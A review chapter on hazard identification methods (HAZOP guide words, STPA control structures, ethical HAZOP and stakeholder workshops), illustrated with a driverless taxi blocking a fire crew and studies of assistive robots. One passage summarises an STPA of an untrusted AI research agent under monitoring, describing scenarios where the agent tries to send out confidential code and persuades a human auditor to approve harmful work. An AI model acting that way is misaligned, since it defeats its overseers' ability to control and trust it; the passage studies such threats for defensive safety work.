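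Bagschik, Reschka, Stolte and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, point out that the standard has no guide words for the specific tasks of an automated vehicle. They proposed separate sets for perception, planning and action, which Hawkins, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, passes on as a starting point for other teams. Applied to the fire scene, the perception words might mean:

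| Guide word | Deviation at the fire |
|---|---|
| No | The hose is missing from the list of objects |
| Non-existent | The software reports a hose where there is only a strip of fresh tar |
| Erroneous | The software labels the hose as a speed bump |
| Too large | The reported scene fills the street, although one lane is free |
| Too small | The reported scene includes the engine but stops short of the hydrant |

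The analyst combines each guide word with a description of the surroundings, because missing a hose at noon behind a row of cones is much less serious than missing it at night in smoke. This addresses a weakness in HAZOP-UML. Guiochet acknowledges that its diagrams and tables do not explicitly include conditions such as light level. But the number of possible scenes is enormous, and Hawkins describes choosing the right level of detail as an open problem.

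These guide words describe errors in the perception software, which often originate in its development. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to the collection and labelling of training data and to the internal layers of the trained model. Its example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. The paper adds the guide words "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (an attacker has altered the data) and "incapable" (nobody can label part of the data).

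For the taxi, "wrong" applied to labelling could mean that somebody marked hoses as speed bumps in the training images. "Incapable" could mean that night-time images were too dark to label. A team could check both by inspecting a sample of images, ideally with a firefighter. The entries for the model's internal layers are less useful. For example, "wrong outputs" caused by a "wrong hyperparameter setting" (a bad choice of training or design options) could apply to almost any model. Qi and colleagues illustrate their method on one vehicle and do not test whether it finds more hazards than an ordinary HAZOP.

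### When to choose guide words, and how they fail

HAZOP works best for a system with a defined workflow, because the team needs a list of functions to go through. It also suits teams with mixed backgrounds. Guiochet reports that engineers from several fields learned HAZOP-UML in a few days, and that people who didn't know UML, including doctors, could follow the simplified diagrams. The leader needs much more preparation, and the NSW Department of Planning warns that its guide is not enough for an inexperienced group.

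If the design is still a sketch, a looser "what if?" discussion may be more practical. Its drawback, according to the UK Ministry of Defence, is that reviewers have no formal structure to help them find oversights. With a HAZOP table, an outsider can see, for example, that the team never applied "late" to the remote assistant's reply.

An analyst can fill in the whole table and still do a poor analysis. In SAPHARI, the analyst considered 2,196 deviations in the sequence diagrams and found a meaningful interpretation for 87, about one in 25. An analyst who has rejected many combinations in a row is likely to give the next one less thought. One sign that guide words are being applied mechanically is a deviation column with entries that only repeat the guide word, such as "late detection", and don't specify how late or relative to what.

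Fatigue makes this worse. The NSW Department of Planning accepts that the work becomes tedious and recommends sessions of no more than half a day. In Pumfrey's aircraft trial, five people got through only seven information flows in two days, though they confirmed a suspected hazard that was missing from the earlier analysis. Many of their questions needed an answer from someone who was not there. Pumfrey concluded that a full team should examine the system at a high level and leave the details to one or two analysts. He found that two people together worked much faster than one, who tended to run out of ideas or get lost in detail.

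Even careful reviewers miss a lot. Jurkiewicz and Nawrocki (2015), in *Automated events identification in use cases*, cite earlier research on software requirements in which people working by hand identified less than a third of the events that could interrupt a planned task. That research was not specifically about hazards, but it is a reason to doubt a team's claim that its table is complete.

Guide words also cannot reveal the hazards of a function that is missing from the list. The taxi's engineers might list "detect", "plan", "brake" and "ask for help", and carefully complete a table for each. But if nobody lists "let a firefighter move the taxi", no row will describe a locked taxi standing on a hose while the crew looks for a way in. Before the first session, a firefighter and a remote assistant could read the list of functions and say what else they need the taxi to do.

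## Finding hazards by analysing control and feedback

A HAZOP team works through a list of functions, so it can miss a function that nobody listed. In STPA, the analyst starts from the people, software and machines that give commands, and works out what information each one needs to command safely. If a fire commander needs a taxi moved and has no way of telling anyone, the analyst can see the problem as a missing line on a diagram.

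Leveson and Thomas illustrate the approach with a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although identical pedals in the real aircraft lasted. When a real aircraft brakes to a halt, its nose dips slightly, but the simulator's software left this movement out. The pilots felt no sign that they had stopped, so they pressed harder and for longer. Adding the missing movement to the software would remove the cause of the breakages, which stronger pedals would leave in place.

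STPA has four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and build loss scenarios.

### Hazards and safety constraints

The team begins with the losses it listed during scoping, from death or injury (L1) to the loss of the company's permit (L6). It then writes down the hazards and links each one to the losses it could cause. For the street with the fire, these might be:

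- H1: The taxi drives over or stands on equipment that a fire crew is using (L1, L2, L3)
- H2: The taxi occupies road space that an emergency vehicle needs (L1, L2)
- H3: The taxi comes too close to people on foot (L1)
- H4: The taxi keeps its passenger close to fire or smoke (L1)

As with the losses, none of these entries includes a component or a cause. A team that writes "the software misses the hose" may not consider other ways a taxi could end up on a hose, such as a remote assistant telling it to go ahead. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards and advise against using the word "unsafe" in any of them, since the hazards are supposed to define what "unsafe" means.

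Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, a rule the system must obey to prevent the hazard. H2 becomes "the taxi must not occupy road space that an emergency vehicle needs". The team can also write a constraint for when prevention fails, such as "if the taxi does occupy such space, somebody must detect this and clear the space within a stated time". Neither constraint includes a technical solution, because choosing one at this stage could rule out a better one.

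### The control structure

In STPA, a controller is any person, organisation or program that gives commands to achieve a goal. In an STPA diagram, commands run down and feedback runs up. Each controller chooses commands based on an internal picture of the situation, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model. This picture can be wrong because feedback is missing, late or misread.

The team has drawn the system boundary widely enough to include the fire service, so the example has four controllers.

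| Controller | Commands | Sources of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| City dispatch | Sends crews and engines to an address | Emergency calls, the commander's radio reports |
| Fire commander | Directs the crew, and has a firefighter wave traffic back | A view of the street, the crew's reports |
| Remote assistant | Answers the taxi's requests with "go ahead", "wait" or "turn back" | The taxi's question and camera images |
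| Driving software | Brakes, steers and accelerates | Cameras, lidar and wheel-speed sensors |

The assistant only gives advice, but its answers count as commands because a command in the diagram does not have to be obeyed. The diagram shows that a controller can send a command, and the later steps examine what happens if the command never arrives or has no effect.

The table contains two chains of command. Dispatch directs the commander, who directs the crew. The assistant advises the driving software, which controls the brakes and steering. The only link between the two chains is a firefighter waving in front of the taxi's cameras. The wave works only if the software interprets it correctly, and the firefighter cannot tell whether it did.

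### Unsafe control actions

The team next asks how each command could create a hazard. There are four possibilities: a controller does not give the command, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The driving software does not brake when a hose lies across the taxi's path | H1 |
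| Given | The driving software stops the taxi in the lane that the second engine needs | H2 |
| Wrong time or order | The remote assistant answers "go ahead" too late, after the crew has begun to pull the hose across | H1, H3 |
| Wrong duration | The driving software keeps the brakes on after the commander needs the lane clear | H2 |

The team analyses people the same way it analyses software. For example, city dispatch might send the second engine into the street from the end the taxi is blocking (H2).

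Each entry has to state the context, because few commands are dangerous in every situation. In the first row the taxi fails to brake, and in the second its braking causes harm. A rule that the taxi must brake for hoses would solve the first problem but could cause the second. The taxi has to stop short of the hose and outside the lane the fire engine needs.

An entry stays in the table even if a safeguard already exists. The taxi may have emergency braking, but Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to assume the worst case, in which the safeguard does not work or is not enough.

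They also describe the four types as provably complete. That claim applies only to the ways a single command can be unsafe, not to the list of commands or the contexts, which the analysts supply. If they leave the fire commander off the diagram, they can fill in every cell and still miss the blocked engine.

### From an unsafe command to its cause

In the last step, the team builds loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen. Take the last row of the table, in which the taxi has stopped in the lane and will not move. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons for an unsafe command, and each suggests a scenario here:

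- The controller fails: the taxi's computer crashes.
- Its decision rule is flawed: the software always waits until the road ahead is clear.
- Another controller gives it an unsafe command: the remote assistant has told the taxi to wait.
- Its picture of the situation is wrong: the software has no information that anyone needs the lane.

The team can take the fourth scenario further by asking who has that information. The commander knows that a second engine is coming and where it has to park, but she has no channel to the taxi or the remote assistant. She can radio dispatch, but dispatch has no link to the operating company. The firefighter can wave the taxi back, but a wave can't convey where the engine needs to go. The information never reaches anyone who can move the taxi, so the second engine is stuck at the corner even though no component has failed and everyone has followed their instructions.

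Reversing the unsafe control action gives a constraint on the software: "the driving software must not keep the taxi stopped in a lane after the fire commander has asked for the lane to be cleared". In the present design, the software could not obey this rule because no request can reach it. The scenario therefore leads to a second constraint:

*The fire commander must be able to have the taxi moved within N seconds of asking, and must receive confirmation that the request has arrived.*

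The team can leave N open until somebody can justify a figure. The fire service is the obvious source, since it knows how long a second engine can wait. A telephone line, a control on the taxi's door and a data link from dispatch could all meet the constraint, and each could cause problems of its own.

Loss scenarios also have to cover safe commands that are not carried out. The remote assistant might correctly tell the taxi to back out of the street, but the message may not get through an overloaded mobile network, or another car may have pulled up behind the taxi.

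### How STPA compares with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that STPA has been compared many times with fault trees, a version of FMEA, HAZOP and other methods. They report that it always found every accident scenario the older methods found, along with many others, and took much less time and money. Their handbook gives no figures for this and refers readers to workshop presentations.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, ran a more independent test, although their research group included a developer of STPA software. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees, applying each method to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-warning system. The students had two hours of training on each method and then two hours to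 write safety requirements for the software.

| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements but was the slowest method, which contradicts the claim that it saves time, at least for beginners. With STPA, the students reported about 36% more requirements than with FMEA but took 23% longer, so they reported only about 10% more per minute. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours and might have found more in a longer session. The students rated the three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

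The experiment provides limited evidence about hazards. It counted software requirements, and the percentages do not show how serious or correct those requirements were. Each method's score depends on only three group reports. The three shares in the first row add up to 100%, so the calculation either assigned each requirement to one method or counted shared ones more than once. The figures therefore cannot show how much the methods overlapped, which a team needs to know when deciding whether to use two of them. The experiment did not test HAZOP.

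Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also summarise a comparison by Leveson and colleagues, who applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and compared the results with those of ARP 4761, a safety assessment process that the aviation industry recommends. They found hazards with STPA that were missing from the older process's results, especially hazards involving software, human factors and operations. One would expect STPA to do well in these areas, but again the method's developers made the comparison.

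The evidence supports using STPA for hazards that arise between controllers, but it gives no good reason to abandon FMEA for failures of single parts.

### An application to frontier AI

STPA can also be used on systems with no moving parts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. At the time, the leading AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards.

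The example is an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and may not be trustworthy. The company oversees the agent with automated monitors, a human auditor who inspects suspicious work, and a team that can shut the deployment down. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this arrangement, so Mylius could compare the results with theirs. The analysis lists six losses and 18 hazards, then focuses on the loss of confidential code and examines four unsafe control actions in detail.

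In one scenario, the team detects an attempt to send code out of the company but delays the shutdown. The causes include commercial pressure to finish valuable research and security staff who lack the authority to overrule research managers. In another, a command to clear the agent's memory fails because of a software bug, and nobody notices because there is no feedback path for checking the result. In a third, the agent persuades the auditor to approve harmful work. The arrangement assumed that the auditor would resist persuasion and had no second check.

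A team that tested only the AI model would have little reason to consider the security staff's authority. An analyst using STPA would consider it, because the shutdown is a command and the analyst has to ask why it might come too late.

Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. The case is suggestive, but the earlier sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, and a full version might have included the causes it omits. A fairer test would ask a second team to find hazards in the same deployment through discussion alone. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have produced similar findings.

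The analysis covers six losses, all to the AI company. Mylius notes that a full study might add losses to other stakeholders, such as damage to national security.

### Objections and replies

STPA is often criticised for taking a lot of expert time. Manzur Tirado, Brown and Valdez Banda (2020), in *Risk and Safety Management of Autonomous Systems*, reviewed practice in aviation, rail, road transport and shipping to find the best method for autonomous ships. They chose STPA because it was the most comprehensive and produced the most safety recommendations, but they also warned about the expert time it requires. They based their judgement on the literature and did not carry out an STPA of a ship.

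The work grows quickly. If each of the four controllers in the taxi example has three commands, the team must consider 48 combinations of command and type, and some will be unsafe in several contexts.

Mylius replies that a team can begin with the losses that matter most and reuse much of the control structure in later analyses. The supporting example is a pilot at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. The report on the pilot estimated that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot shows that a small STPA is feasible, but the estimate relied on hindsight, and one of the report's two authors was Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook.

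A harder problem is that STPA cannot supply accident probabilities. Manzur Tirado and colleagues point out that the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, calls for them in its Formal Safety Assessment. They consider the methods that do supply probabilities too simple to trust for autonomous ships. They propose extending STPA, combining it with an older method, or developing a new one.

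Leveson and Thomas would answer that software and people do not fail at random, which is a good reason to distrust a precise figure for "software misses hose". But the taxi company still has to choose between paying for better hose detection and paying for a channel for fire commanders, so it needs some idea of how often each problem occurs. It seems sensible to combine methods. STPA could identify "the commander cannot reach anyone who can move the taxi" as a cause, and the team could add it to a fault tree and use fire service records to estimate how often it would matter.

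Critics also object that the results depend on the analyst. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available guide when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. This supports qualitative analysis in general, but two expert teams could still reach different results. The student experiment cannot show whether they would, because only one group applied each method to each system.

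Some of the variation probably comes from how people use the terms. In *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot*, Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues (2023) applied STPA to a robot that works alongside people and to an autonomous mobile robot. They stress correct vocabulary and discuss how analysts can build confidence in their results. They found that real-world examples and practical guidance were hard to find. They offer a list of losses and hazards for mobile robots and a more systematic way to structure some of the steps, which should help different teams start their analyses in the same way.

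Leveson and Thomas say that people trained in other methods often write component failures where STPA calls for hazards. Drawing a command as feedback is a less serious mistake, because although the search for unsafe commands will skip it, the later search for missing feedback should uncover the same scenario. Later steps compensate less reliably for a controller left off the diagram.

Pissoort and colleagues also distinguish between new and existing systems. A team designing a new taxi can start with an incomplete diagram and use the gaps to decide which channels to build. If the taxi is already in service, the team has to find out how people really communicate, which may differ from the written procedure, and changes will cost more.

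### Language models as hazard analysts

Filling in one cell for every command and type is slow and repetitive, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, ten of them about STPA. The models produced useful suggestions quickly, but they also missed rare hazards, repeated themselves, wrote generic entries, left assumptions unstated and proposed weak safeguards.

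The length of the analysis varies greatly between models. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, had five models carry out STPA on an automatic emergency braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183. The researchers repeated the analysis with other random seeds for every model except GPT-4o, and each model's counts mostly varied far less than the gap between those two averages.

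The researchers' software tried to enforce completeness by creating a slot for every combination of controller, command and type. For each slot, the model had to describe an unsafe control action or explain why none applied. But the model also proposed the controllers and commands, so a model that drew a simpler control structure had fewer slots to fill. Human analysts face the same problem, since even a complete table can miss unsafe control actions if the diagram behind it is incomplete. The counts also do not show how many entries were correct.

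Eight of one model's answers were cut off, and the software recorded them as "not applicable". This leaves a trace in the log, but someone who reads only the table could mistake an unanswered question for a finding of no hazard.

Studies that checked the entries found many errors. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites two of them. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios from four leading models were valid. In a 2024 study, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote.

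Extra entries can be correct, though. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a language model classified 75 hazard-loss pairs from the STPA handbook by whether the hazard could lead to the loss. Some of the links it added were false, but the researchers judged others to be real links that the handbook's experts had missed. The handbook is public, so its examples may have been in the model's training data. For this reason, Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend testing models on unpublished or newly written cases.

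Many of these results come from models well behind the best available by late 2026, so the error rates probably overstate those of current systems. Better models would not remove the need for people who know the setting. If the taxi's design documents do not mention that the fire commander has no channel to the company, a model can suggest the possibility, but someone has to ask the fire service whether it is true.

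Siddique argues that the order of work also matters, because people who start from a model's draft tend to check its contents and spend less time looking for what is missing. In Siddique's example, which uses assumed numbers, a person working alone finds 85% of the hazards and a model finds 65%. When the person reviews the model's draft, four factors reduce the chance of spotting each hazard the model missed: the draft's framing (0.8), time spent on checking (0.3), self-doubt (0.7) and a shorter deadline (0.6). The chance falls to 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 9%. Together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09, or about 68% of the hazards, less than the person would have found alone.

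If the person works first and the AI then suggests additions, the same calculation gives about 90%, but this ignores the shorter deadline. If the factor of 0.6 also applies to the person's first analysis, the result drops to about 67% and the advantage disappears. By this calculation, working first helps only if managers do not use the AI as a reason to cut the time for the analysis.

None of the factors has been measured in safety work. The closest evidence Siddique cites is a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

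For the taxi, the team could draw the control structure and write a first list of unsafe control actions with the firefighter and the remote assistant. It could then ask a language model which controllers, commands and contexts are missing. Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend linking every suggestion to its source and having an expert accept, edit or reject it, recording the reason for important decisions. If the model suggests that dispatch could warn the company about a fire, for example, the team should check the dispatch procedure and talk to a dispatcher before adding the warning to the diagram.

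## Which hazards operators and affected people add

Guide words and control diagrams are limited by what the people using them know. Several research teams have recently included operators or affected people in identifying hazards or in related design work. The most detailed account concerns a robot for breast screening.

### A robot that supports patients during an X-ray

X-ray mammography, the standard test for early breast cancer, requires a woman to hold several awkward positions. Some women with little upper-body strength, including many wheelchair users, cannot do this, and a radiographer cannot hold them in place because of the radiation. MammoBot, a prototype from the University of York, supports the patient with two robot arms. Heat-sensing cameras follow her posture without taking recognisable pictures, and force sensors help the software make the arms hold her firmly but gently.

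*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team looked for hazards before building a clinical version. A radiographer on the team helped map the existing screening procedure. Roboticists explained which tasks the robot arms could safely do and where a person would have to supervise. Representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity, described the physical and psychological difficulties that people with limited mobility may face while being positioned for a mammogram.

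The team turned all this into a diagram with eight main stages, from starting the robot to releasing the patient. The charity's advice influenced the decision to include comfort checks, how the robot prepares and positions patients, and when patients can report discomfort. The team wrote 19 requirements from the diagram.

They then applied SHARD's five guide words to each step of the diagram and used STPA to examine what people might do wrong. The STPA produced 35 unsafe control actions, along with seven general errors, such as trusting the automation too much. Stefanakos and colleagues labelled each unsafe action as a radiographer's or a patient's. Some typical examples are:

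| Stage | Radiographer | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting posture | Accepts the detected posture before the patient has settled | Misunderstands an instruction and stands or sits wrongly |
| Moving the arms | Relies on the robot and misses signs of discomfort | Does not report pain because communicating is difficult |
| Taking the X-ray | Triggers it in a hurry, before checking that the patient is still | Moves involuntarily |
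| Releasing the patient | Skips the check on image quality | Moves away before the arms have returned to a safe position |

Separating radiographers' errors from patients' errors is useful because they need different safeguards, although "error" is an odd word for a patient's involuntary movement. Radiographers' errors are mostly acting at the wrong time, misreading the robot's status or relying on it too much, so the team gave them clearer status displays and extra confirmation steps. Patients move, misunderstand or cannot easily speak up, so they need simple instructions and a stop signal that takes little effort. Training would do little for patients because they would encounter the robot only about once every three years.

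One hazard is that the X-ray fires before the patient and the arms are still. The team found it with SHARD by applying "early" to the step "capture X-ray". The possible causes were technical, such as a failed interlock, and the effects included a poor image, a repeat exposure and an unnecessary dose of radiation. Using STPA, the team also identified a hurried radiographer as a possible cause.

The original requirement was for the robot to maintain the patient's posture and notify the radiographer of any deviation. A radiographer could miss the notification and take the X-ray anyway. The revised version allows an exposure only when the posture is stable, the arms are still and the patient is ready, all at the same time. A new requirement, R24, also keeps the X-ray locked until the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed, so a hurried radiographer can no longer trigger it alone.

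The team tightened all 19 requirements and added eight. They attribute ten of the revisions to SHARD alone, four to STPA alone and five to both. The four from STPA alone concern checking on the patient's wellbeing, relaxing the arms, explaining delays and reassuring her.

### How much of this came from the participants

The study had no comparison group, so the stakeholders may not deserve credit for all these changes. Engineers using the same two methods might have thought of an early X-ray on their own. The patient representatives also had a limited role. Stefanakos and colleagues list radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts as contributors to the SHARD analysis, but no patients or charity staff.

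The charity may still have influenced the list of hazards through the diagram. One of the diagram's decision points is whether the patient is all right. The team applied all five guide words to this decision point and rated three of the resulting deviations as high hazards, including the possibility that a rushed radiographer marks a distressed patient as "OK". Without it, the team would not have had these deviations to rate. But a radiographer could also have suggested the check, and the paper does not record who proposed it.

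Patients might have made more difference to the severity ratings. If the robot fails to release a patient on time, she remains held in position and grows more uncomfortable or tired. Stefanakos and colleagues rate this as an "annoyance", the lowest of their four levels, although elsewhere they rate prolonged discomfort as a medium hazard. A patient who cannot free herself from two robot arms might well rate it higher than medium.

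They acknowledge that the scale has only one level for non-physical harm, although such harm can range from mild irritation to deep distress and can build up over a session. They propose adding levels with the help of patients and clinicians. New ratings could change which hazards the team deals with first, even if the list of hazards stayed the same.

### Comparing a robot with what people expect of it

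A robot can harm people without touching them, by deceiving them, embarrassing them or gradually taking over their decisions. Researchers often call the sources of such harm ethical hazards, and BS 8611, a British standard, lists many of them. According to *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025), the list includes deception, inappropriate trust and addiction to a robot. A team still has to work out which of these hazards its robot might create, and whether the list leaves any out.

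Menon and colleagues (2024) presented EHAZOP, or ethical HAZOP, a method in which the team looks for deviations from what the user expects instead of from the design intent. A robot that works exactly as designed can therefore still produce a deviation if nobody has told the user how it is meant to behave.

One test case was a home robot's social function. The robot tracks what the user does and how she looks, and if she seems lonely, it suggests a video call with a relative. A team might ask what would happen if the robot did this more often than the user expected, or if it had the opposite of the expected effect.

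The participants found 11 ethical hazards for this function. They judged that they would probably have missed three without the method, and two were absent from BS 8611. Menon and Rainer, describing what appears to be the same workshop, name two new hazards, "erosion of confidence" and "lack of associative control". In the second, the robot's reaction to an activity changes what the activity means to the user. For example, a man who enjoys sitting by the window might start to see it as a sign of loneliness because the robot keeps offering to call his daughter.

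All five participants co-wrote the paper. They developed the method, applied it and judged how well it had worked, so their opinion that they would have missed three hazards is weak evidence. The comparison with BS 8611 is easier for an outsider to check, although an experienced analyst might also think of hazards missing from the standard. Neither result shows what an older person living with the robot would have added.

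Applied to the taxi at the fire, the method might produce entries like these:

| Guide word | What the person expects | What happens | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less | The passenger expects to be able to open the door | The taxi keeps it locked while it waits for advice | She feels trapped as smoke drifts towards the car |
| Late | The passenger expects someone to speak to her at once | The remote assistant has a queue of requests | She panics and climbs out in front of the second engine |
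| Opposite | The passenger tells the taxi to stop | It drives on to find a better place to stop | She believes that she has no control over the car |
| In addition | The family expects a passing car | The car is also filming them in their nightclothes | They lose privacy and dignity |

The published guide words refer to the user's expectations, but the family in the last row is not using the taxi. A team would have to repeat the exercise for each affected group, and would be guessing at that group's expectations unless it asked.

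### Fiction writers and school students

*X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025), the successor to EHAZOP, was meant to make it easier for people without technical training to take part. It added a preparatory method called CHAZOP, or creative HAZOP, in which participants use guide words to improve a written description of the robot, for instance by asking whether readers learn something too late. Another group then reads the description and uses EHAZOP to look for ethical hazards.

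Professional and amateur fiction writers in Belfast tried CHAZOP on their own fiction. Most found it helpful for their writing, but it may not make a robot's behaviour easier to understand.

The first EHAZOP workshop involved five university researchers with backgrounds from architecture to robotics, and the second involved 13 school students aged 13 to 17. Both groups considered the video-call function, a reminder to take medication and an exercise coach. They identified hazards such as a user forgetting that she agreed to be monitored, or relying on the coach so much that she no longer notices when her body needs exercise.

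Including students broadened participation beyond researchers. Menon and colleagues chose them because new technologies are likely to affect them, and their class already had a computer ethics event planned. But people who need medication reminders are often older or ill, and the organisers did not set out to recruit them for either workshop. Menon and Rainer report only the first workshop's findings because they had not yet fully analysed the students' results.

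### Attachment, ownership and clutter

In *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) asked a wider range of people about robots that coach users in mental wellbeing. They held three workshops at the University of Cambridge with 22 participants: six visitors to a science festival, 12 attendees of a conference for women in computer science, and four researchers interested in the history and philosophy of science. The festival visitors tried a robot, and the others watched a video.

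Participants mentioned a few physical hazards, such as the robot falling off a table or a child breaking it and getting hurt. They said more about emotional harm. Users might become attached to a machine that cannot return their affection, or confide too much in it. One participant described the disappointment of having to explain who you are to a robot that has already supported you. A routine software reset could cause this, and an engineer might not think of it as a hazard.

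Some concerns were about the robot's owner. The philosophy group said they would not use a wellbeing robot if their employer could see the data. They feared staff might have to "perform a type of wellness", and an employer might use the robot to silence complaints. They appeared to trust healthcare providers more. The same robot can therefore be much more hazardous in an office than in a clinic, and a team that examined only its hardware and software would miss this. In an STPA, the employer would need its own box in the control structure because it decides who uses the robot and who sees the results.

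Other participants worried about the price, and about advice that assumes a white, Western user. One said a robot might only be able to talk about "yoga and green juice".

Axelsson and colleagues gave participants a form with headings for six issues, including data security, equality and emotional consideration, and unsurprisingly participants wrote about these subjects. Physical safety was also on the form but attracted less concern. The participants were mostly well educated and were not selected for having used mental health services.

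The public cares about more than feelings. *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (Higgins, Potter and colleagues, 2025) describes seven workshops with older people, carers, and health and housing staff. The 61 recorded participants include some people counted twice because they attended two sessions. The groups discussed imaginary robots, including a supporting arm for the stairs, a cleaner and a toileting aid.

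These participants often raised trip hazards. They accepted that any machine will fail but wanted it to "fail safely". For example, they wanted the stair robot to call for help if it breaks down with someone halfway up the stairs. They also pointed out that many older people have moved to smaller homes, where a robot has to work in cluttered rooms. Some worried that scammers could reach them through the technology.

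The two studies probably differ more because of the robots than because of the participants. A small robot that sits on a table and talks has few ways to injure anyone, whereas a robot on the stairs has many. The older participants also knew their own homes well. Their requests sometimes conflicted, since they wanted robots to be unobtrusive but also easy to see so that nobody would bump into them. A designer who heard only the request for unobtrusive robots could build one that people bump into.

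The frailty workshops collected design requirements rather than analysing hazards, so nobody rated the trip hazards or traced them to their causes. Higgins and colleagues also excluded people with technical backgrounds from the sessions at this stage. This gave the older participants more room to speak, but nobody was there to say which dangers depended on how a robot was built.

### Psychological losses without passengers

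Analysts can also find psychological hazards without a workshop. Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA for this purpose without consulting passengers, in *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*. From published research, they took four things that matter to a vehicle's occupant: trust, a sense of control, predictability and a sense of support. They then derived losses such as shock, anxiety and loss of trust.

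In one example, a driverless car turns into a street lined with parked cars, and a pedestrian and a dog step partly into the road. Both stop in time. The car brakes hard, although it could have slowed down and steered round them. The occupant is startled, does not know why it stopped and fears that another car will hit it from behind. The analysis traces this experience to two unsafe control actions, the abrupt braking and the lack of an explanation. In an ordinary safety analysis, the stop might count as a success because nobody was hurt.

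Sirgabsou and colleagues drew on studies of how people respond to automation, so passengers had some indirect influence. That may be enough to identify common reactions such as shock, but the resulting list has gaps that passengers or bystanders might have noticed. The losses concern only people in the car, although the hard braking also surprises the dog walker. The framework refers throughout to a "human driver" who can ask to take control, which a passenger in a driverless taxi cannot do. Sirgabsou and colleagues acknowledge that their example may not cover an occupant who is not an operator.

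The framework treats loss of trust as a harm, but a passenger who stops trusting an unreliable taxi has learned something useful. The list of losses doesn't include trusting a vehicle too much, although one participant at Cambridge worried about people trusting wellbeing robots too much. A company has a commercial interest in being trusted, so its analysts may be quicker to list too little trust as a problem than too much.

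The severity ratings also need input from passengers. Sirgabsou and colleagues based them on a method for judging psychological risks at work. They rated fear or anxiety S3 when it came from a loss of perceived safety, but a lower S2 when it came from unpredictability. Passengers might not make that distinction. The planned next steps include a review by a panel of experts, such as vehicle developers and psychologists, but the researchers do not mention passengers.

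### Mapping a system with the people who handle complaints

STPA depends on the diagram of commands and feedback, so the diagram is a sensible place to involve outsiders. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tried this with Avola, a program that applies welfare benefit rules in a Dutch city. Caseworkers see its recommendation and make the final decision. The city describes the program in a public register of algorithms.

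The study involved eight people: four municipal staff, two staff of the municipal ombudsman (an independent office that mediates between citizens and the city) and two from civil society organisations. Six took part in the mapping workshops. The researchers drew a first map, mostly from the register, and each participant corrected and extended a copy. The researchers then merged the copies, using a different colour for each group's additions, and carried out the STPA themselves.

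Each group's additions reflected its work. Municipal staff added the politicians who commission and approve the system. Civil society staff added more ways to complain, including through the data protection authority and the courts, and asked what happened to reports of errors. One of the civil society staff pointed out that caseworkers might feel unable to disagree with Avola because they were short of time and had to justify each disagreement in writing.

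The ombudsman's staff added the least. One said that their work was about "the human interest" and that the map represented a completely different way of thinking. The other observed that the contact between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. Their few contributions were still useful. One suggested that Avola might receive out-of-date personal data, and the researchers built this into a loss scenario in which the caseworker trusts the program, misses the mistake and refuses benefits to someone who is entitled to them.

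In another scenario, that person complains. If staff deal with each complaint separately, nobody may notice that many people have the same problem, and the developers never receive a request to correct it. The researchers built this scenario from a participant's question about error reports and an internal assessment showing that the city did not track error rates.

De Troya and colleagues conclude that they could not have found these hazards from the public register alone. The register is a weak comparison, because it was never meant to describe the system fully. The researchers also had interviews and internal documents that an expert team could have used without any workshops. No benefit claimants or caseworkers took part. De Troya and colleagues defend the choice of intermediaries by arguing that people may know they have been harmed but need expert help to prove it. Intermediaries also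 see many cases, although they mostly hear from people who managed to complain.

Much of this approach would work for a physical machine, such as a driverless taxi. If a taxi runs over a firefighter's hose, the firefighter may report it to a station officer. The team could ask the firefighter, the officer and the company's staff to draw where the report goes next, and might find that it never reaches an engineer.

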